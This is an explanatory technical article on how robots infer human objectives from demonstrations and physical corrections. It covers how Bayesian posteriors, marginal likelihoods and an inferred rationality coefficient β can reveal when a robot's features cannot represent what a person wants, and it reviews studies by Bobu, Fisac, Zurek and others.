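θ′ = θ + K × (corrected feature − planned feature), where K = vH / (H²v + N)

v′ = (1 − KH)v

The correction appears in the first formula but not in the second. The variance shrinks by the same amount whatever the person does. (With a more complicated planner, H depends on the current estimate, so earlier corrections can affect the variance indirectly.)

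Take the earlier example of the (3, −1) push, which was meant to move the cup away from the person's body. Each unit of weight on height lowers the path by 1, so H is −1. Start with v = 1 and N = 1:

| Push | Estimated weight on height | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (3, −1) | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| (3, −1) | 1.08 | 0.25 |

The person doesn't care about height, so the right weight is 0. The robot's estimate started at 0 and is now more than two standard deviations away, while its variance has fallen to a quarter. The filter takes smaller steps than the ordinary rule, which would have reached a weight of 3, but its uncertainty shrinks even as its estimate gets worse.

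In Losey and O'Malley's method, the robot can calculate the covariance before the person has corrected anything, so it can choose a starting position or a virtual scene in which a correction will reduce its uncertainty most. After training, it can avoid regions where its weights are still uncertain. They tested the learning part in simulation with a robot carrying coffee past a laptop and a table. The simulated person moved only the single point of the path that was most in error, which broke the filter's assumptions about noise. The filter still learned faster than the fixed-step rule, which shows that it can cope with clumsy corrections. But the paper assumes that the human and the robot both know the features, and the simulated person cared only about those features. The simulation therefore didn't test what happens when the corrections are about something the robot can't represent.

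### Could the robot detect the misfit some other way?

The argument so far concerns the posterior. A defender of Bayesian methods could fairly reply that a robot has other information too.

#### The normalising constant

Bayes' rule does calculate something that reflects the overall fit, namely the denominator. It is the probability of the input averaged over the prior, and statisticians call it the marginal likelihood. For the five demonstrations above it is

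½ × 0.047⁵ + ½ × 0.018⁵

or about one in 8.5 million. The robot uses this number to rescale its belief and then usually throws it away. This objection is correct: the information that cancels out of the posterior is still there in the constant.

It is hard to know what counts as a low marginal likelihood. A real arm has an enormous number of possible trajectories, so any particular one is improbable even if the robot has exactly the right hypothesis. With continuous trajectories, the marginal likelihood is a density whose value depends on the units. If the robot records its joint angles in degrees instead of radians, the density falls by a factor of about 57 for every angle in the trajectory, though the fit is the same. The marginal likelihood also depends on the prior. If the robot has one excellent hypothesis among a thousand useless ones and starts with equal belief in each, the marginal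 likelihood will be about a thousand times lower than the likelihood under the good hypothesis.

The robot therefore needs something to compare the number with. It could use the probability of the demonstrations it would expect if one of its hypotheses were right. Someone who cared about the table would hug it five times in a row with a probability of 76%, but would avoid their own body five times in a row only about once in four million. The robot could also use the Boltzmann model with β = 0, in which the person moves at random. Each of the three trajectories then has a probability of one third, so the five demonstrations together have a probability of 1 in 243. They are about 35,000 times more probable under random movement than under the robot's two hypotheses at β = 5, which is a good reason to distrust those hypotheses.

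The comparison must also include the part of the input that doesn't fit. The Kalman filter in the height example predicts that corrected heights will differ from the plan with a standard deviation of about 1.4 at the first push, so a drop of 1 looks normal. The suspicious part of the push was the three units sideways, which the filter never receives because it observes only features. A marginal likelihood calculated from the features alone would therefore not reveal the misfit.

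#### A wide posterior

The robot should be cautious when its posterior is spread out, but this doesn't show that all its hypotheses are wrong. The robot may have seen very little input, or the input may not determine a weight, as when the laptop was in another room throughout.

A narrow posterior does not show that any of the hypotheses is right. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that for smooth models with finitely many parameters, the posterior still approaches a narrow bell curve when the model is wrong. The curve centres on the closest hypothesis but may have the wrong width. In their example, the model assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1 around an unknown mean, so the posterior's width depends only on the number of measurements, however scattered they are. If the true standard deviation is 5, a 95%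 interval based on 100 measurements will contain the true mean only about 30% of the time.

Uncertainty and misfit also call for different responses. If the robot's features are wrong and it reacts to a wide posterior by collecting more input, it only becomes more confident in a wrong objective and has less reason to let the person overrule it.

#### A hypothesis for everything else

The most direct fix is to add a "none of the above" hypothesis to the list. If the robot gives this hypothesis 5% of its prior, it no longer has to divide all its belief among objectives that don't fit.

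But Bayes' rule can only update the catch-all if the designer specifies how likely each trajectory would be under it, and "the person wants something else" does not imply any particular behaviour. The natural choice is to treat all trajectories as equally likely, so each of the three trajectories from before gets a probability of one third. The catch-all's probability then rises from 5% to 35% after one demonstration, 82% after two and 97% after three.

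Suppose the designer had also listed 57 absurd trajectories, such as carrying the cup twice around the kitchen, with costs so high that they have almost no chance under either named hypothesis. The catch-all spreads its probability evenly over all 60 trajectories, so the demonstrated one gets only 1/60, or about 0.017, which is less than the 0.047 it gets under the table hypothesis. After the same five demonstrations, the probability of the catch-all has fallen from 5% to 0.06%, and the robot is once again 99% sure about the table. The person behaved the same way in both cases, so the results differ only because the designer listed more absurd trajectories.

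A more informative likelihood can avoid this, but it has to come from somewhere. In their 2018 method for corrections, Bobu and colleagues in effect include a catch-all, for pushes that no θ explains well. They assume that such a push changes the robot's features at random, with a Gaussian distribution centred on the features of the current plan:

P(Φ_D | poorly explained) ∝ exp(−λ‖Φ_D − Φ_R‖²)

Here λ sets how large these accidental changes tend to be. This still describes only how a poorly explained push changes the features, and the accidental drop of one unit could just as well have been deliberate. The method therefore also uses evidence about how efficiently the person's push changed the features, and it learns what efficient and inefficient corrections look like from recordings of people's pushes.

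## Measuring how well the hypotheses explain the input

Random movement (β = 0) explained the five demonstrations that kept the cup away from the person far better than either of the robot's hypotheses did at β = 5. A robot with β fixed at 5 never makes that comparison. Bobu and colleagues make the comparison part of the update by treating β as unknown and inferring it together with the weights. Bobu reasons that if the person's choices look poor under every hypothesis, the right hypothesis is probably not in the robot's set.

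### The joint belief and the flag

The robot now keeps a belief b(θ, β), which gives a probability to every pair of a hypothesis and a value of β. After a demonstration x, Bayes' rule changes it to

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

with the usual rescaling. To find the probability of a single θ, the robot adds up the pairs that contain it. The same update applies in principle to physical corrections, though a robot can't compute it fast enough while someone is pushing and has to approximate it.

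If some θ explains the demonstration well, the pairs that combine this θ with a high β gain probability. If the demonstration is far from optimal under every θ, each θ fits better with a low β, and the belief moves to low values of β everywhere. Bobu and colleagues call the inferred β the robot's situational confidence. They suggest that the robot raise a flag when

argmax_β b′(β | θ) < ε for every θ in Θ

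Here b′(β | θ) is the robot's belief about β assuming hypothesis θ is correct, and argmax_β gives the most probable value of β. The robot therefore flags the input only if this value is below the threshold ε under every hypothesis, so a single hypothesis that explains the input well prevents a flag. Whether the robot should ask the person, ignore the input, or do something else after a flag is a separate decision.

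### Five demonstrations with β inferred

In the example with three trajectories, suppose β can be either 0 or 5. Together with the table and laptop hypotheses, this makes four pairs, each with a starting probability of 25%. The person again avoids their own body every time. That trajectory has a probability of 1/3 at β = 0, compared with 0.047 (table) and 0.018 (laptop) at β = 5, so the belief changes as follows:

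| Demonstrations | Belief that β = 0 | Belief in the table hypothesis | The same belief with β fixed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 91% | 52% | 73% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 87% |
| 5 | 99.997% | 50.0% | 99% |

After five demonstrations, β = 0 is about 17,700 times as probable as β = 5 under the table hypothesis, and the ratio is even larger under the laptop hypothesis. With ε = 1, the robot raises the flag. Its belief in the table hypothesis also returns to about 50%, without any special rule for ignoring input, because a demonstration carries no information about θ when β is 0.

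If someone who does care about the table hugs it five times, the probability that β is 5 rises instead to 98.9%, and the probability of the table hypothesis reaches 99.5%. The robot can now distinguish this person from the one who avoided their own body, which it could not do with β fixed. But it learns more slowly. After one table-hugging demonstration, it is only 79% sure of the table hypothesis, compared with 99% when β was fixed, because a person moving at random would also hug the table a third of the time.

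A single demonstration can also raise the flag by mistake. A person who cares about the table and chooses as the model predicts at β = 5 will show the person-avoiding trajectory about 5% of the time. If this is their first demonstration, β = 0 is seven times as probable as β = 5 under the table hypothesis, which raises the flag. If they also give four good demonstrations, β = 5 is about nine times as probable as β = 0, and the flag is not raised.

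### What makes β high or low

With only two values, it is hard to see what the inferred β measures. Suppose instead that β can be any nonnegative number. For a given θ, the logarithm of the Boltzmann model is

log P(x | θ, β) = −β C_θ(x) − log Σ exp(−β C_θ(x̄))

and its slope in β is

E_β[C_θ] − C_θ(x)

The first term is the model's expected cost, which is the average cost of all the trajectories, each weighted by its probability at the current β. It comes from differentiating the sum. The second term is the cost of the trajectory that the person chose. A higher β fits better as long as the person's choice is cheaper than the model expects. (With several demonstrations, their average cost takes the place of C_θ(x).)

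As β rises, the model shifts probability towards cheap trajectories, so the expected cost falls and the slope falls with it. The fit therefore has at most one peak, and its position depends on the cost of the person's choice:

- If the choice is the cheapest one available, the slope stays positive, and the best β is the highest value on the robot's list.
- If it is better than average but not the cheapest, the best β is where the expected cost equals the observed cost.
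- If it is no better than average, the best β is 0. At β = 0 the expected cost is the plain average of the alternatives, so the slope starts at zero or below and never becomes positive.

The five demonstrations belong to the last group. Under the table hypothesis, each has a cost of 0.6, while the three trajectories average 0.53. Under the laptop hypothesis, each has a cost of 0.8, while the three trajectories average 0.6. Four demonstrations that stay close to the table and one slip have an average cost of 0.12 under the table hypothesis, which gives a best β of about 3. β can therefore describe someone who is clumsy but whose objective the robot can represent.

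### Which alternatives count

The slope at β = 0 compares the person's choice with an average, so it depends on which trajectories are included in that average. The 57 absurd trajectories from the previous section, which defeated the "none of the above" hypothesis, distort this measure too. If each has a cost of 10 under both hypotheses, the average cost under the table hypothesis rises from 0.53 to about 9.5, and the person's trajectory, at 0.6, looks excellent by comparison. If β can only be 0 or 5, then after five demonstrations β = 5 is about 180 times as probable as β = 0 under the table hypothesis. The robot therefore raises no flag and is again 99% sure about the table.

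This similarity arises because, at β = 0, the model treats all listed trajectories as equally likely, as the catch-all hypothesis did. The joint belief is also still an ordinary posterior, so it only compares the pairs on its list with each other. But β adds the range between random and nearly perfect behaviour, which helps a good deal here. If the robot can choose any β, the best value for both hypotheses is about 0.7, just high enough to explain why the person never carries the cup twice around the kitchen. With each hypothesis at its best β, the five demonstrations favour the table over the laptop by only 1.6 to 1.

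But a low β only slows the robot's learning and doesn't stop it unless β is exactly 0. After fifty such demonstrations, the odds in favour of the table hypothesis would be about 140 to 1, although β would still be about 0.7. A robot that relied only on its belief about θ would therefore make the same mistake as before, but later. This is why the flag rule checks β under each hypothesis, however probable that hypothesis has become.

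β measures whether the person chose better than the listed alternatives, so a useful list contains things a person might plausibly have done instead. Nobody can list every trajectory of a real arm, so the designer must choose a sample, and that choice partly determines which inputs the robot treats as well explained.

### Why the weights need a fixed length

The cost is a weighted sum of features, and β multiplies the whole sum. Multiplying the weights by any positive number c and dividing β by c therefore changes nothing:

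(β/c) · (cθ)·Φ(x) = β · θ·Φ(x)

For example, θ = (0, 1, 0) with β = 5 gives every trajectory the same probability as θ = (0, 5, 0) with β = 1. No demonstration could distinguish the two pairs, so a robot that allowed both could report either high or low confidence for the same behaviour. Bobu and colleagues avoid this by giving every θ a length of one. The direction of θ then represents the trade-off between features, and β represents how closely the person follows it.

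In a sense, earlier methods had this information too. Ziebart and colleagues absorbed β into the weights, so if the features explained people's choices poorly, the weight vector would have been short. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) derives their method and shows that the slope for each weight is the difference between the observed and expected values of its feature. The slope in β makes the same comparison along the direction of θ. But the length of the weight vector makes no difference to a planner, so a robot that only passes its weights to one loses the warning that the features explain the person's choices poorly.

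Even with the length fixed, the scale of β depends on the units of the features. If a designer records the distance to the table in centimetres instead of metres, the cost under θ = (0, 1, 0) becomes a hundred times larger and the best β becomes a hundred times smaller, although the person's behaviour hasn't changed. A β of 3 may therefore be high for one robot and low for another, so it is only meaningful when compared with values that the same robot infers from other input. The features also need roughly comparable scales if the robot uses one threshold for all the hypotheses. Otherwise, a person who is equally careful about the table and the laptop could appear careful about one and careless about the other.

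For the same reason, the designer can't reuse another robot's ε. Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing ε using a few simulated trajectories like those in their examples. A perfect demonstration of something the robot could represent gave the highest β on their list, a real person's imperfect demonstration of the same thing gave a moderately high one, and a perfect demonstration of something the robot couldn't represent gave the lowest values. The threshold should fall between the values for the last two. But to simulate the third kind, the designer has to think of something the robot has no feature for, and a different omission might produce a different β.

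### Predicting where people will walk

Bobu and colleagues took the idea from research on predicting pedestrians. Researchers in that field had usually called β the rationality coefficient and taken a low value as a sign that the person was irrational. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) reinterpreted β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's behavior. A person who walks around a puddle of coffee is behaving sensibly, and looks irrational only to a robot that doesn't know about the puddle.

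The robot was a small quadcopter that had to cross a room where someone was walking. It assumed the person was heading for a known goal by the shortest route, and it kept a belief over roughly ten values of β. Each step the person took was evidence about β, just as a demonstration would be. When the person's goal was also uncertain, the robot could keep a joint belief over β and a list of possible goals.

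A low β widened the predictions. If the goal is five metres away and the person takes one-metre steps, a sideways step leaves them 1.1 metres farther from the goal than a step straight towards it. Under the model, the sideways step is about 59,000 times less likely than the straight one at β = 10, but only about 5% less likely at β = 0.05. The robot repeats this calculation for each future step, so its predictions form a narrow path towards the goal when β is high and spread in all directions when β is low. The planner rejected any point where the predicted probability of a collision was above 1%, so wider predictions generally meant larger detours.

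#### Forgetting old evidence

A person may walk straight towards a goal for a while and then swerve. If the robot weighed all the evidence equally, the long predictable stretch would make it slow to react. The later version of the method, by Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, forms the basis of a chapter in Bajcsy's thesis. There, the robot mixes a little of its starting belief b₀ back in before each new observation:

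b(β) ← (1 − r) b(β) + r b₀(β)

The small number r sets how quickly old evidence fades. Bobu and colleagues' update for demonstrations does not let old evidence fade. If someone in the three-trajectory example hugged the table ten times and then switched to protecting their own body, β = 0 would become the more probable value under the table hypothesis only after six of the new demonstrations.

#### What the tests showed

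Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared inferring β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three methods did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the robot that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance from them. It stayed farther away than the robots with fixed values and reached its goal sooner. In a third setting, people visited two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which the robot did not know was a goal. All three robots kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster.

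These results support the idea that one number can track changes in how well a model fits. They are weaker evidence that inferring β beats a well-chosen fixed value, since the fixed values 0.05 and 10 were deliberately extreme. The replayed walkers also couldn't react to the robot. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later demonstrated the method with a real quadcopter and a real pedestrian. Bajcsy shows the quadcopter colliding with the pedestrian when β is fixed at 20, and avoiding her when it infers β, even though she turns unexpectedly.

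*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extended the approach to several people, with a separate β for each. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (March 2026), Lu, Bui and colleagues used a graphics processor to make predictions for one person about 125 times a second, from a joint belief over five values of β and ten goals. They then tested a wheeled robot among up to five people. Even with this faster inference, the predictions at first covered most of the free floor and made the robot too cautious, so the researchers ruled out high speeds for anyone standing still. There were also some near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour.

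The quadcopter already had its own objective and used β to decide how far to trust its forecast of a pedestrian's movements. In the work by Bobu and colleagues, the robot is trying to work out what its own objective should be, and a low β means that it shouldn't learn much from the input. It also has less data, because a person teaching a robot arm may give one demonstration or a couple of pushes, whereas a pedestrian supplies a new action at every timestep.

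### How β differs from other measures

A robot needs to track both posterior variance, which measures how undecided it is between its hypotheses, and β, which measures how well those hypotheses explain the input. If the laptop was in another room during every demonstration, posterior variance is high but so is β, and more varied demonstrations would help. After the five demonstrations in this section, posterior variance is just as high but β is low, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help the robot choose between its hypotheses.

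#### Predictive checks

Statisticians often test a fitted model with a posterior predictive check. They draw hypotheses from the posterior, simulate new data from them, and see whether the real data look unusual by comparison. The robot with β fixed at 5 could do this by counting how many of five demonstrations avoid the person. Its posterior strongly favours the table hypothesis, under which all five would avoid the person in only a tiny fraction of simulations, so the check would reveal the misfit.

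Unlike inferring β, this check hardly depends on the 57 absurd trajectories, because the table hypothesis almost never produces them in the simulated data. The check can also use information that the robot's features leave out. For the push that moved the cup three units sideways and one unit down, it could compare the size of the sideways movement with what people usually produce by accident.

It is hard to decide what the check should count. Counting demonstrations that avoid the person is an obvious choice only to someone who already knows what the hypotheses leave out. The check also uses the same demonstrations to fit the posterior and to test it, which can make a poor model look better than it is. With a lot of data, it can detect misfits too small to matter. It also doesn't determine how much the robot should learn from the input, whereas the joint update automatically reduces learning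 as β falls.

#### Tempered posteriors

Generalised Bayesian methods offer another way to learn less from data that a model fits badly. One approach, which statisticians call tempering, raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

b′(θ) ∝ P(x | θ, β)^η · b(θ)

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Grünwald and van Ommen proposed a method of this kind, called Safe Bayes, to fix the failure they had found in curve fitting. For each candidate η, the method goes through the data in order and measures how well hypotheses drawn from the tempered belief, based on the earlier observations, predict the next one. It then keeps the η that gave the best predictions.

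Tempering looks much like lowering β, since both multiply the cost by a smaller number. But β also appears in the denominator of the Boltzmann model. Writing Z(β) for the sum in that denominator, the two likelihoods are

tempered: exp(−ηβ C(x)) / Z(β)^η

with a lower β: exp(−ηβ C(x)) / Z(ηβ)

The numerators are the same, but the denominators generally differ, by an amount that depends on the hypothesis. In the three-trajectory example with β = 5, tempering with η = 0.2 means that each person-avoiding demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the table hypothesis by 1.21. Lowering β from 5 to 1 instead gives a factor of 1.16. The difference is small here, but in other cases changing β can reverse which hypothesis a demonstration favours. Tempering never does this, because raising two likelihoods to the same positive power preserves their order.

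The denominator also lets a robot infer β with Bayes' rule. For every β, the probabilities of all the trajectories add up to one, so a low β can make odd behaviour more probable only by making good behaviour less probable. Hugging the table has a probability of 0.946 at β = 5 and 0.333 at β = 0, so a demonstration of it favours the higher value. A tempered likelihood has no such trade-off. Any probability below one gets closer to one as η falls, so 0.946 raised to the power η is largest at η = 0. If the robot treated η as one more unknown in the likelihood, even perfect demonstrations would push its estimate of η towards zero, where it learns nothing. Safe Bayes therefore needs a separate way to choose η.

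Tempering with a fixed η also can't stop the robot from eventually becoming certain of a wrong hypothesis. With η = 0.2, the robot in the three-trajectory example would be 99% sure about the table after 24 demonstrations instead of five.

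## Estimating confidence from demonstrations

A reader can work out the joint belief on paper when there are only three trajectories, two hypotheses and two values of β. For a real arm, all three sets are infinite, so Bobu and colleagues replaced them with finite lists in their 2020 experiments. They chose the simplest approximations that made the calculation possible and do not present them as a contribution, but the lists help determine which demonstrations the robot considers well explained.

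### The algorithm

The robot has the three features from the coffee scene: efficiency, table and laptop. Each weight can be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 27 combinations. The all-zero combination is excluded, and scaling the other vectors to length one makes seven of them duplicates. For example, (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both become (0, 1, 0). That leaves 19 hypotheses for θ. β can take nine values from 0.01 to 100, each roughly three times the one before. The robot therefore has 171 pairs of θ and β, and it starts with the same probability for each, about 0.6%.

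The third list stands in for all the trajectories the person could have shown. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random weight vectors of length one and let a trajectory optimiser find the cheapest trajectory for each, until there are 1,500 trajectories.
2. Compute the three features of the person's demonstration and of each sampled trajectory.
3. For each of the 171 pairs, compute exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x̄)), where the sum runs over the 1,500 samples.
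4. Multiply the result by the current belief in that pair, and rescale so that all 171 probabilities add up to one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next demonstration.

The robot does this after the person has finished, so the calculation can take as long as it needs.

### What the approximations cost

The list of weights is coarse. It omits (0.6, 0, 0.8), for example, which would describe someone who worries about the laptop but also dislikes detours. The nearest hypothesis gives efficiency and the laptop equal weight. Even a perfect demonstration from this person may look slightly imperfect under all 19 hypotheses, which would lower β although the robot has every feature it needs. The list also contains no negative weights, partly because of the trajectory optimiser's limits, so it cannot represent someone who wants the cup high above the table, even though the robot measures distance from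 the table.

The list of hypotheses grows quickly with more features or more possible values per weight. With three possible values per weight, d features give 3^d − 2^d distinct hypotheses, which is 19 for three features but 6,305 for eight. Bobu and colleagues say that larger problems would require either sampling from the belief or keeping only the best estimate.

The list of β values has no zero, so the robot never ignores a demonstration completely. Even at β = 0.01, a cost difference of 1 between two trajectories changes their relative probability by 1%. A demonstration that fits perfectly can raise β to at most 100.

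The sample of 1,500 trajectories is the weakest of the three approximations. Bobu and colleagues call it a heuristic that "cannot be justified theoretically", though they found that it worked well in practice. Its one clear advantage is that it leaves out absurd trajectories, such as carrying the cup twice around the kitchen, because every trajectory in it is the best way of pursuing some mix of the robot's features. In the earlier example, such absurd alternatives made a poorly explained demonstration look good.

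But this also sets a high standard, since the robot compares a path that someone traced by hand with an optimiser's output. How much one demonstration can raise β depends on which trajectories the procedure sampled. Suppose 750 of the 1,500 samples stay outside the sphere around the laptop, where the laptop feature is zero. Under the laptop hypothesis, a demonstration that also stays outside gets a value of about 1/750 when β is high and 1/1,500 when β is close to 0, so it favours a high β by only 2 to 1. If just 150 samples stayed outside, the same demonstration would favour a high β by 10 to 1. Importance sampling, which Bobu and colleagues suggest as a replacement, would correct for how often the procedure draws each kind of trajectory.

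Another quirk of the formula in step 3 is that its sum leaves out the person's own trajectory. If that trajectory has a lower cost than every sample, the "probability" can exceed one and keeps growing with β, so the robot favours the highest β on its list.

### Three test demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues first tried the algorithm on three single demonstrations of moving a cup from a shelf to a table. The joint belief can be pictured as a grid with the 19 hypotheses on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical axis.

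In the first case, the trajectory optimiser produced a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table. The belief peaked sharply at θ = (0, 1, 0), the correct hypothesis, and β = 100, the highest value available.

In the second case, a real person demonstrated the same thing. The peak stayed at the correct hypothesis, but it was lower and at a moderately high β, and more of the probability was spread over other pairs. This is the expected result when the robot can represent the objective but the teacher is a little clumsy.

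In the third case, the optimiser again produced a perfect demonstration, but this time of keeping the cup away from the person's body. The belief had no peak and lay in a band along the bottom of the grid, at the lowest values of β. It was spread almost evenly across all 19 hypotheses, as happens whenever β is close to 0. This flawless demonstration received a much lower β than the clumsy one in the second case, so β measured more than the teacher's skill, at least in this example.

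### Twelve people and four tasks

The main test used demonstrations from 12 people. Each person practised moving a seven-jointed JACO arm by hand, then guided it as it carried a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard, past a laptop, to just above a table. The researchers told participants what to prioritise, gave the robot the same three features in every scenario, and ran the inference on the recordings afterwards.

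They expected the belief to settle on the right hypothesis with a high β when the robot had the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, they expected the belief to stay uniform over the hypotheses, with a low β. For each scenario, they calculated the belief after single demonstrations and after all 12 together:

| What people prioritised | Did the robot have the feature? | Belief after one highlighted demonstration | Belief after all 12 |
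|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | Yes | Laptop hypothesis, β about 100 | Laptop hypothesis, β about 1 |
| Distance from their body | No | Spread over all hypotheses, low β | Same, with more probability on the lowest β |
| Distance from their body, with the person in a different place | No | Laptop hypothesis with high β for one; spread out with low β for another | Low β, laptop hypothesis slightly ahead |
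| Closeness to the table | Yes | Several hypotheses that favour the table, no clear peak | Table hypothesis, fairly high β |

#### Avoiding the laptop

Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and a belief centred on the laptop hypothesis. The robot's measure makes this task easy to do perfectly, because a detour outside the sphere scores zero whether it is smooth or wobbly. In the other two demonstrations, the person brought the cup too close to the laptop.

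Those two demonstrations had a large effect on the pooled result because the robot has to explain all 12 with a single β. At β = 100, a demonstration with a cost 0.5 higher than a perfect one's is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely, while at β = 1 it is only 1.6 times less likely. Two careless people can therefore outweigh ten careful ones, and the peak fell from about 100 to about 1. Despite the lower β, the belief was more concentrated on its peak than after the single demonstration, so the robot had become more certain that people cared about the laptop.

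This makes it harder to choose the threshold ε for raising a flag. A threshold of 3 would accept the highlighted demonstration but probably flag the pooled set of 12, even though all 12 were meant to teach the same objective. A designer would need one threshold for single demonstrations and another for pooled ones, or a separate β for each person.

#### Avoiding one's own body

When people kept the cup away from their bodies, β was low under every hypothesis, as the researchers had predicted. Pooling all 12 demonstrations moved even more of the probability to the lowest values of β, which strengthened the evidence that the hypotheses fitted badly.

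The researchers then repeated the task with the person in a different place and the arm's start and end unchanged. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also stayed well clear of the laptop. The robot interpreted the highlighted path from this group as a demonstration of avoiding the laptop, with a high β. Bobu and colleagues describe this confident mistake about a missing feature as a clear limitation. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and the highlighted path from this group gave a low β under every hypothesis. When the researchers pooled both groups, β stayed low but was slightly higher for the laptop hypothesis than for the rest.

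The person's wish and the robot's features were the same in both scenarios, so the successful result in the first depended partly on where the person happened to be. Also, only the second group of demonstrations cast doubt on the first, and a robot in someone's home might only ever see one group.

#### Staying close to the table

The last scenario had the opposite problem. The robot had the relevant feature, but single demonstrations did not clearly show what people wanted.

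The table feature adds up the cup's height above the table at every point on the trajectory, so the best trajectory lowers the cup to just above the tabletop immediately and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which is a smoother and more natural motion. Suppose the cup starts 50 cm up and the path has 11 points. A steady descent to the table gives a total of 275 cm, while a path that reaches the table in two steps gives 75 cm. The robot therefore rates the careful demonstration as much worse than the quick descent, with a total nearly four times as high.

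After the highlighted demonstration, the robot favoured several hypotheses that gave the table a high weight, but no single one stood out. With all 12 demonstrations, it settled on (0, 1, 0) with a reasonably high β. Pooling the demonstrations helped because small advantages multiply. If each demonstration favours the right hypothesis over a rival by 1.5 to 1, all 12 together favour it by about 130 to 1.

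### How strong the evidence is

These results show a qualitative separation. In the two straightforward scenarios, the belief looked as the method predicts, even with demonstrations from real people. In the other two, at least some single demonstrations misled the robot or left it unsure. The belief had a clearer peak after the misread demonstration, where the peak was wrong, than after the highlighted table demonstration, where the robot had the right hypothesis, so a designer who saw only those two beliefs would have trusted the wrong one.

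Bobu and colleagues did not test a detector. They set no threshold and counted no flags, so the study gives no rates of missed misspecification or false alarms. The only count of individual demonstrations is the ten out of 12 for the laptop. Even if those ten counted as correct decisions by a detector, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. The study tested only one missing feature, distance from the person's body, in one task with one arm. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost depended on only a few features and that they did not show how the method degrades.

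The demonstration study also didn't measure what a robot would gain from inferring β. The robot never acted on what it had learned, and the researchers didn't compare the method with a fixed β or a predictive check. A stronger test would set ε using some missing features and then count the errors on different ones.

### Later work on inferring β

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, also kept a joint belief over an objective and a β, using nearly the same mathematics, but they interpreted β as a measure of the person's expertise. (Their β is a temperature, so a high value means noisy behaviour.) In simulation, their performance measures were on average two orders of magnitude smaller (smaller is better) than when the robot made incorrect assumptions about the person's preferences and expertise. This is good evidence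 for inferring both quantities when the objective is in the robot's set, but it does not test whether β can be used to detect that the objective is missing.

The two interpretations can call for opposite responses. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues suggest that a robot could change how often it helps people according to their expertise. If the person is really an expert at something the robot has no feature for, extra help would get in their way. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues recognise the related risk that nothing in a finite list of hypotheses may explain a person's behaviour well, so they search a continuous space of weights and β. This removes errors from a coarse list, but the robot still has the same features.

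Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimated one shared reward, along with a separate β for each demonstrator and a personal bias in how each perceives that reward. Demonstrators with a higher β count for more in the estimate of the shared reward. The method would suit the laptop scenario, where it could give ten people a high β and two a low one. In the basic version, however, each person's bias is a weighted sum of the robot's features, so it can't represent a wish to keep the cup away from one's body. Separate values might still help a designer interpret a low β. If only one person's β is low, that person may be clumsy, while a low β for everyone points to a problem with the robot's model.

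#### A robot that acted on its confidence

The most direct follow-up with numbers comes from Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*. Here a person steers the arm remotely, and the robot tries to work out which of several known tasks they are doing so that it can help. Each task has its own cost, and the robot estimates a β for each one from the movement so far:

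β = tk / (2 × excess cost)

In this formula, t is the number of timesteps so far and k the number of dimensions in each action, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. To find the excess cost, the robot adds the cost so far to the cost of the cheapest way to finish, then subtracts the cost of the best trajectory from the start. After 20 timesteps, an excess cost of 7 gives β = 10, and an excess of 70 gives β = 1. The formula needs no sample of 1,500 trajectories, because it approximates the integral with a bell curve around the best one. (In practice, Zurek and colleagues also added a small constant to the excess cost, which keeps β finite when the person moves perfectly.)

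The robot gives the person a share of control equal to 1/β, up to 100%. In one test, a simulated seven-jointed arm moved along an ideal path to a goal that the robot did not know. Ordinary uncertainty failed as it had in the earlier examples. The robot's belief quickly put nearly all the probability on one of its known goals, and a robot that relied on this belief would have taken control away from the person. But β stayed low for every known goal, so with β the person would have kept full control.

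Eleven people then used the system through a keyboard. When the robot did not know their task, they made significantly smaller errors and pressed fewer keys if it inferred β than if it assumed β = 1. Their results were about the same as with no assistance, which is the best one could expect in that case. When the robot did know the task, inferring β was no worse than the standard method, within a small margin.

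This is stronger evidence than the 2020 demonstration study provided, because the robot acted on β and the researchers measured the consequences. But the study was small and done in simulation, and the robot chose from a short list of tasks instead of learning weights on features. Zurek and colleagues did not report how often the robot correctly detected an unknown task, and they warn that a very noisy operator doing a known task could appear to be doing a new one.

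#### Where the method stood in 2026

Recent work still often sets β by hand. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues cite the 2020 method for estimating β together with θ, but give each feature its own β to represent how carefully the person attended to it. The probability of a demonstration then depends only on the products β₁θ₁, β₂θ₂ and so on. If the product for the laptop is close to zero, the person may not care about the laptop, or they may care but not have paid attention to it. Demonstrations alone can't distinguish these cases, and fixing the length of θ no longer helps.

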